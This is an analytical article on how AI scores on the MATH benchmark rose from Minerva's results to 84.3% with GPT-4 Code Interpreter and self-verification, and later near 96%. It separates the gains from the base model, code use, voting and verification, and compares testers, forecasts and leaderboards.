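The abstract of the August 2023 version presents the result as a rise from 53.9% to 84.3%. The 53.9% is the score that Zheng, Liu and colleagues got with progressive hints and no code. The two scores came from different testers, prompts, tools and numbers of answers, so the 30-point difference doesn't measure the effect of CSV alone.

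The 69.7% that Zhou and colleagues measured themselves is a fairer baseline, and it leaves a rise of 14.6 points. The Decoder, a technology news site, used this baseline but credited the gain mainly to self-verification. The August version gave no score for voting without CSV, so readers couldn't see that voting alone accounted for most of the gain. The 2024 version added that score and dropped the "53.9% to 84.3%" comparison from its abstract.

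Zhou and colleagues cite OpenAI's process reward model (PRM) as an earlier approach to verification, but they don't compare their result with the PRM's 78.2%. The two tests used different sets of problems and very different numbers of answers per problem, and OpenAI's generator wrote its solutions without running code. The six-point gap therefore doesn't show that code checks are better than a PRM at finding the right answer.

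### The test set and repeating the experiment

Zhou and colleagues don't say how many MATH problems they used, but their results suggest they used all or nearly all of the 5,000 in the test set. Averaging their subject scores, weighted by each subject's number of problems in the full set, gives the published totals to within 0.02 points. A smaller sample with the same mix of subjects could also produce that match, but the paper also lists how often the solutions used various Python packages, and the rarest appears in 0.02% of them, or one in 5,000. Two of the scores, 69.69% and 69.29%, don't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 5,000, so those runs may be missing a few problems.

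Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly through OpenAI's public services. Zhou and colleagues used the version of GPT-4 inside ChatGPT, which OpenAI could change at any time, and they give no version number.

The dated GPT-4 models that OpenAI offered to developers are no substitute either. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* (2026) gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the June 2023 model, and by mid-November OpenAI no longer listed that model among its upcoming shutdowns. The exact CSV prompt is also uncertain, because the two versions of the paper word it differently but report the same 73.54%.

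Zhou and colleagues also ran CSV on two versions of CodeLlama, an open model that anyone can download. The larger version's MATH score rose from 9.1% to 13.4%, and the smaller one's rose from 6.6% to 10.2%. These gains are about as large in points as GPT-4's, so CSV doesn't depend entirely on a single discontinued product. But they don't confirm the 84.3% result, which required a much stronger model and 16 answers per problem.

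### A test on original problems

*Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) provides evidence from outside MATH. Davis and Aaronson wrote 105 new high-school and college problems in mathematics and science, and tried them on GPT-4 with each of the two plug-ins. Wolfram Alpha is a service that answers mathematical and factual queries. Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI at the time.

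| Problem set | Code Interpreter | Wolfram Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 32 numerical problems with arbitrary details | 10 | 8.25 |
| 53 questions that need no calculation | 34.2 | 30.7 |
| 20 numerical problems of more natural interest | 13.8 | 14.3 |

Random guessing would have earned 22.6 points on the 53 questions. Davis and Aaronson warned that the scores mean little in themselves, because the question sets are small and reflect their tastes. They were confident that the plug-ins helped, but they ran few tests of GPT-4 without plug-ins and had no experimental evidence for the size of the benefit.

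Code Interpreter failed on 22 of the 32 arbitrary numerical problems. Davis and Aaronson attributed only one failure, tentatively, to a miscalculation. Most of the others involved a wrong formula, a wrong analysis or a misunderstood question. As in the divisor problem, a program can correctly carry out a calculation that the model set up wrongly.

GPT-4 also didn't always use the tool when it should have. One problem called for compound interest over many years, which a few lines of Python can calculate. The model worked through the years without running any code and got the wrong answer. On a question about a very small probability, it ran code but estimated the answer by random simulation, which is unreliable for rare events.

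GPT-4 was also weak at spatial reasoning. When asked whether Joe and Beth could each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other, it said no with either plug-in, although the lake is long enough to make this possible.

GPT-4 did better on more familiar material. In a study by Tanuj Kumar and Mikhail Kats, which Davis and Aaronson list on their website, GPT-4 with Code Interpreter solved all 13 introductory problems in vector calculus and electromagnetism. Kumar and Kats ran each problem ten times and took the most frequent answer, so voting may have helped there too.

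In September 2024, Davis gave the same 105 problems to o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model. *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024) reports that the model did significantly better but was still well short of perfect, and that problems involving spatial reasoning often still caused trouble. The problems and answers had been online for a year by then, so this test offers less protection against leaks than the first.

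## How much of the rise came from the base model

A better base model probably accounts for slightly more than half of the rise from Minerva's scores in 2022 to 84.3% in August 2023. Code, voting and checking produced the rest. This estimate is rough because nobody has run all of these methods on both models with the same problems and prompts.

### The main scores side by side

| Model | Extra training | Tools | Answers per problem | Test problems | Score |
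|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 540B | 26 billion tokens, mostly mathematical | none | 1 | 5,000 | 33.6% |
| Minerva 540B | same | none | 64, majority vote | 5,000 | 50.3% |
| GPT-4, unknown prompt | not given | not given | not given | not given | 42.2% |
| GPT-4, long worked examples | none added | none | 1 | 5,000 | 50.4% |
| GPT-4, 4-shot | none added | none | 1 | 5,000 | 52.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 generator | 3 billion tokens of mathematical text, then its own correct solutions | none | 1,860, majority vote | 500 | 69.6% |
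| OpenAI's GPT-4 generator | same, plus a PRM to choose answers | none | 1,860, best-of-N | 500 | 78.2% |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter | not published | code forbidden | 1 | about 5,000 | 60.8% |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter | not published | Python | 1 | about 5,000 | 69.7% |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter with CSV | not published | Python | 1 | about 5,000 | 73.5% |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter | not published | Python | 16, majority vote | about 5,000 | 79.9% |
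| GPT-4 Code Interpreter with CSV | not published | Python | 16, weighted vote | about 5,000 | 84.3% |

The difference between two rows shows a method's effect only if the rest of the setup is the same. That is true within the Minerva rows, the two rows for OpenAI's generator and the Code Interpreter rows, but the testers, prompts and training also differ between those groups. The 69.6% score took 1,860 answers per problem without code, while the nearly identical 69.7% took a single answer with a Python interpreter.

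### From 42.2% to 84.3%

The scores that Zhou and colleagues list seem to divide the rise neatly into 27.5 points for Code Interpreter, 3.9 for code-based self-verification (CSV) and 10.8 for voting. But the 27.5 points also include a change of GPT-4 version, which the score without code helps to separate:

| Change | Subtraction | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Different GPT-4 version, prompt and possibly tester | 60.8 − 42.2 | 18.6 |
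| Free use of code | 69.7 − 60.8 | 8.9 |
| CSV | 73.54 − 69.69 | 3.9 |
| 16 answers and a weighted vote | 84.32 − 73.54 | 10.8 |

The largest part of the rise, the 18.6 points from 42.2% to 60.8%, is the least reliable, because nobody knows which prompt produced the 42.2%. The gap is 10.4 points if measured from the 50.4% GPT-4 reached with long worked examples, and 7.9 points if measured from Google's figure of 52.9%. More than half of the 18.6 points may therefore reflect a low baseline. The rest could come from further training or from the prompt, and no published test separates the two.

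The comparison is cleaner in OpenAI's study because both methods selected from the same solutions. The process reward model (PRM) scored 78.2% and majority voting scored 69.6%, a difference of 8.6 points, or 43 problems out of 500. Lightman and colleagues also weighted the votes by the reward model's scores, with no noticeable improvement. They published no single-answer score for the generator, so we can't calculate from their study how much voting itself added.

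### Minerva and GPT-4 with voting on both sides

The best comparison of the two models uses their majority-voting scores, 50.3% for Minerva and 69.6% for GPT-4. Neither model used code, so the 19.3-point difference comes mostly from the models and their extra training.

The setups still differ in three ways. GPT-4 had 1,860 votes per problem and Minerva had 64, though more votes would have added less than two points to the largest Minerva's score if the levelling-off that Lewkowycz and colleagues measured applies to it. GPT-4's score has a standard error of about 2.1 points because it comes from only 500 problems. OpenAI had also trained its generator on correct solutions to MATH training problems, while Minerva was given only four worked examples in its prompt.

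These 19.3 points are 57% of the 34-point rise from Minerva's 50.3% to 84.3%. The share is similar using single-answer scores. Code Interpreter scored 60.8% without code, 27.2 points above Minerva's 33.6%, which is 54% of the 50.7-point rise to 84.3%. Both estimates of the base model's share include the effects of all of OpenAI's training, including any practice on MATH-style problems, and the second also includes the effect of a different prompt.

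### Why the order of subtraction matters

The shares also depend on which change comes first, because voting doesn't add the same number of points to every model:

| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Votes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 14.1% | 25.4% | 256 | 11.3 |
| Minerva 62B | 27.6% | 43.4% | 256 | 15.8 |
| Minerva 540B | 33.6% | 50.3% | 64 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4 | 50.4% | 69.6% | 1,860 | 19.2 |
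| GPT-4 Code Interpreter | 69.7% | 79.9% | 16 | 10.2 |

GPT-4 scored 69.6% with voting, 36 points above Minerva's single-answer score of 33.6%. The change of model accounts for 16.8 of those points (47%) if it is counted first and 19.3 (54%) if voting is counted first. Voting accounts for the rest in each case, and neither order is more correct.

However, the GPT-4 row combines two different setups. The 50.4% comes from ordinary GPT-4 on all 5,000 problems, while the 69.6% comes from OpenAI's specially trained generator on 500. If Google's 52.9% is used as the single-answer score, voting adds 16.7 points to GPT-4, the same as for Minerva, and the order in which the gains from the base model and voting are counted no longer matters. The evidence that stronger models gain more from voting therefore comes mainly from the three Minerva sizes, which Lewkowycz and colleagues tested with the same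 prompt.

A result in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) helps to explain the pattern. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem with probability p and a particular wrong answer with probability q. If p is larger, the chance that the wrong answer gets at least as many of N votes is at most

e^(−N(√p − √q)²).

If q is larger, the same expression limits the chance that the right answer wins. Suppose a single sample gives the right answer 40% of the time, its main rival 20% of the time, and each other answer only rarely. The chance that the right answer loses to the rival is at most about 11% with 64 votes and 0.02% with 256. If the two probabilities are reversed, voting makes the result worse, because the wrong answer almost always wins.

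As the number of votes grows, a model's score approaches the share of problems on which its most common answer is correct. Voting helps a weak model little because it has few such problems, and it can add less to a very strong model, which already solves most of them with one answer. Voting added 10.2 points to Code Interpreter's score and 11.3 to the smallest Minerva's, but this was a third of the problems Code Interpreter had missed and only 13% of those Minerva had missed.

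### Steinhardt's breakdown of the gain

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-creator of MATH, attempted a finer breakdown in August 2023 while settling a forecasting contest he had started two years earlier. Forecasters had predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on MATH and three other benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. They expected 12.7% on MATH in 2022, but Minerva reached 50.3%.

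Steinhardt counted 69.6%, OpenAI's majority-voting score, as the record for June 30, 2023. The contest's rules barred systems trained on test problems, which ruled out the PRM's 78.2%. His July 2022 forecast had been slightly too high, and the result fell at its 41st percentile.

He put the gain over Minerva at 18 points (the exact difference is 19.3) and guessed at its sources:

- 4 points from a better balance between model size and training data
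- 5 points from GPT-4's larger size
- 2 points from more training data
- 8 points from training the generator on its own correct step-by-step solutions
- minus 1 point from less extra training on mathematical text

By this account, the base model contributed 11 of the 18 points. But OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the amount of its training data, so the first three figures depend on assumptions about both.

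The 8-point figure is the weakest part of Steinhardt's estimate. He took it from another study, in which similar training raised a different model's GSM8K score from 74% to 82%. Lightman and colleagues intended their version of this training only to teach a format, and they didn't test the generator without it.

Other scores also suggest that 8 points is too many. GPT-4 reached 50.4% to 52.9% with one answer per problem and no such training. If voting added 16.7 points, as it did for Minerva, GPT-4 would reach 67.1% to 69.6%. That leaves at most 2.5 points for all of OpenAI's extra training, whereas Steinhardt's guesses imply about 7. This check is rough too, because the GPT-4 that outsiders tested had gone through instruction training and OpenAI's generator had not.

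Steinhardt's last item compares OpenAI's 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text with Minerva's 26 billion, but the first number is the size of a dataset and the second is the amount the model processed during training. OpenAI trained its generator on two passes through its dataset, or about 3 billion tokens. Steinhardt acknowledged that the stricter filtering of OpenAI's data, or mathematics in GPT-4's earlier training, might have made up for the smaller amount. His list has no separate item for the MATH training problems that OpenAI had mixed into GPT-4's training data.

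### Whether scores with code should count

Soon after the contest closed, a commenter pointed out that scores on MATH had reached 84.3% if Code Interpreter counted. Another, who had helped collect the human scores for MATH, objected that it shouldn't count. Many mathematics contests, including the AMC and AIME, ban calculators, and the human test-takers had worked without them. The objector worried mainly about brute force, because a short script can try 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem and find the one that works, which turns the problem into a test of writing simple scripts.

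The first commenter replied that the text of a related question on the forecasting site Metaculus did not rule out code. The objector said an early 2022 comment on the site had specified the restriction, though the question itself might have omitted it.

Another argument was that the distinction is artificial, because the calculator runs on the same hardware as the model and a language model could in theory contain a part that imitates a calculator. The objector answered that a human brain also computes, yet everyone understands that "no calculators" bans a device and not mental arithmetic.

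Free use of code added only 8.9 points on MATH as a whole, which doesn't support the objector's view that code would remove nearly all of the information in such problems. Brute force may matter more on AIME problems, which are among the hardest in the set, and code helped more at the higher difficulty levels. Excluding code is still necessary for comparisons with Minerva, OpenAI's 69.6% or the human scores, which all exclude it. For someone choosing a system that comes with a Python interpreter, the score with code is more useful.

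### Measuring methods in training compute

Percentage points are also hard to compare across tests. In December 2023, Tom Davidson and three colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it.

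Verification uses a trained scoring model to pick the best of 100 solutions, and its estimated gain is equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold. On GSM8K, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one, although the larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Verification also made the smaller model's answers take about 200 times as much compute to produce, so it moves much of the computation from training to use.

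Davidson and colleagues based their eightfold estimate for process supervision on OpenAI's MATH scores. With outcome feedback, OpenAI's small models scored about 52%, and its large ones, which used 200 times as much pretraining compute, scored 72%. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point improvement is equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute. But OpenAI's two large reward models differed by only 5.8 points, which is equivalent to about 4.6 times the compute. Both figures are rough because the line is based on only two points.

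The measure becomes unreliable when extra compute barely improves the baseline. PaLM, Minerva's starting point, reached only 8.8% on MATH even at its largest size. By the straight-line method, Minerva's extra training plus voting was equivalent to using 1,200,000 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high. They also expected the combined gain from several methods to be smaller than the product of the separate gains.

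Minerva's scores show a smaller gain from voting. The 62-billion-parameter version scored 43.4% with voting, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored 33.6% with a single answer, despite using roughly nine times the pretraining compute. However, the larger model was trained on less mathematical text (26 billion tokens against 109 billion), so part of the smaller model's lead may come from that difference.

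### What later models score with one answer

On January 1, 2025, Metaculus settled a question from Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*, at 94.8%, 10.5 points above the best score of 2023.

Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard from a model-testing company, lists scores for 60 model entries on 500 MATH problems. Its published method describes a prompt with one worked example and mentions neither voting nor tools. In January 2026, the top three were Gemini 3 Pro with 96.4%, Grok 4 with 96.2% and GPT-5 with 96.0%. The gap between first and third is two problems, or 0.4 points, which is smaller than the standard error of about 0.8 points at that level. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off near the maximum.

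Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models only on the 1,324 level-5 problems in the test set because the easier ones no longer distinguished between models.

Scores for the same model also still differ widely between testers. DeepSeek reported 97.3% for its R1 model, but Vals AI measured 92.2%. That 5.1-point gap is larger than the 4.2 points between R1 and the top model on the Vals AI list.

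These results show that a model no longer needs a Python interpreter or 1,860 attempts to pass 84.3%. Developers may have trained the gains from sampling into the models, since reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can make the right answer more common in a model's output. But the results don't establish this, because the newer models also differ from GPT-4 in size, data and design. Vals AI also warns that their training data may include the test problems, which have been public for years.

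Single answers have also become much longer. Minerva could write at most 512 tokens per solution. On one problem in the Vals AI test, o3-mini used about 2,700 tokens and R1 wrote more than 26,000 characters, or roughly 7,000 tokens at the same ratio of characters to tokens. An answer that long has room for several attempts and checks, so some of the work that researchers once spread over many samples may now happen within one response.

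Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 76.8% on MATH when it answered directly and 91.6% when it reasoned at length first. That 14.8-point gain is close to what voting added for the two larger Minerva models. The later Claude Opus 4.1 gained only 2.4 points from extended reasoning (93.0% to 95.4%), so it did nearly as well without it. A direct test of whether training had given a model the gains from sampling in a single answer would compare its voted score before such training with its single-answer score afterwards.

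Researchers still use voting on harder problems. In November 2026, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* used a majority vote over 16 answers as the baseline for three open reasoning models on 150 competition questions. It then tested when to overrule that vote, using eight more answers from the same model, from programs or from a second model.
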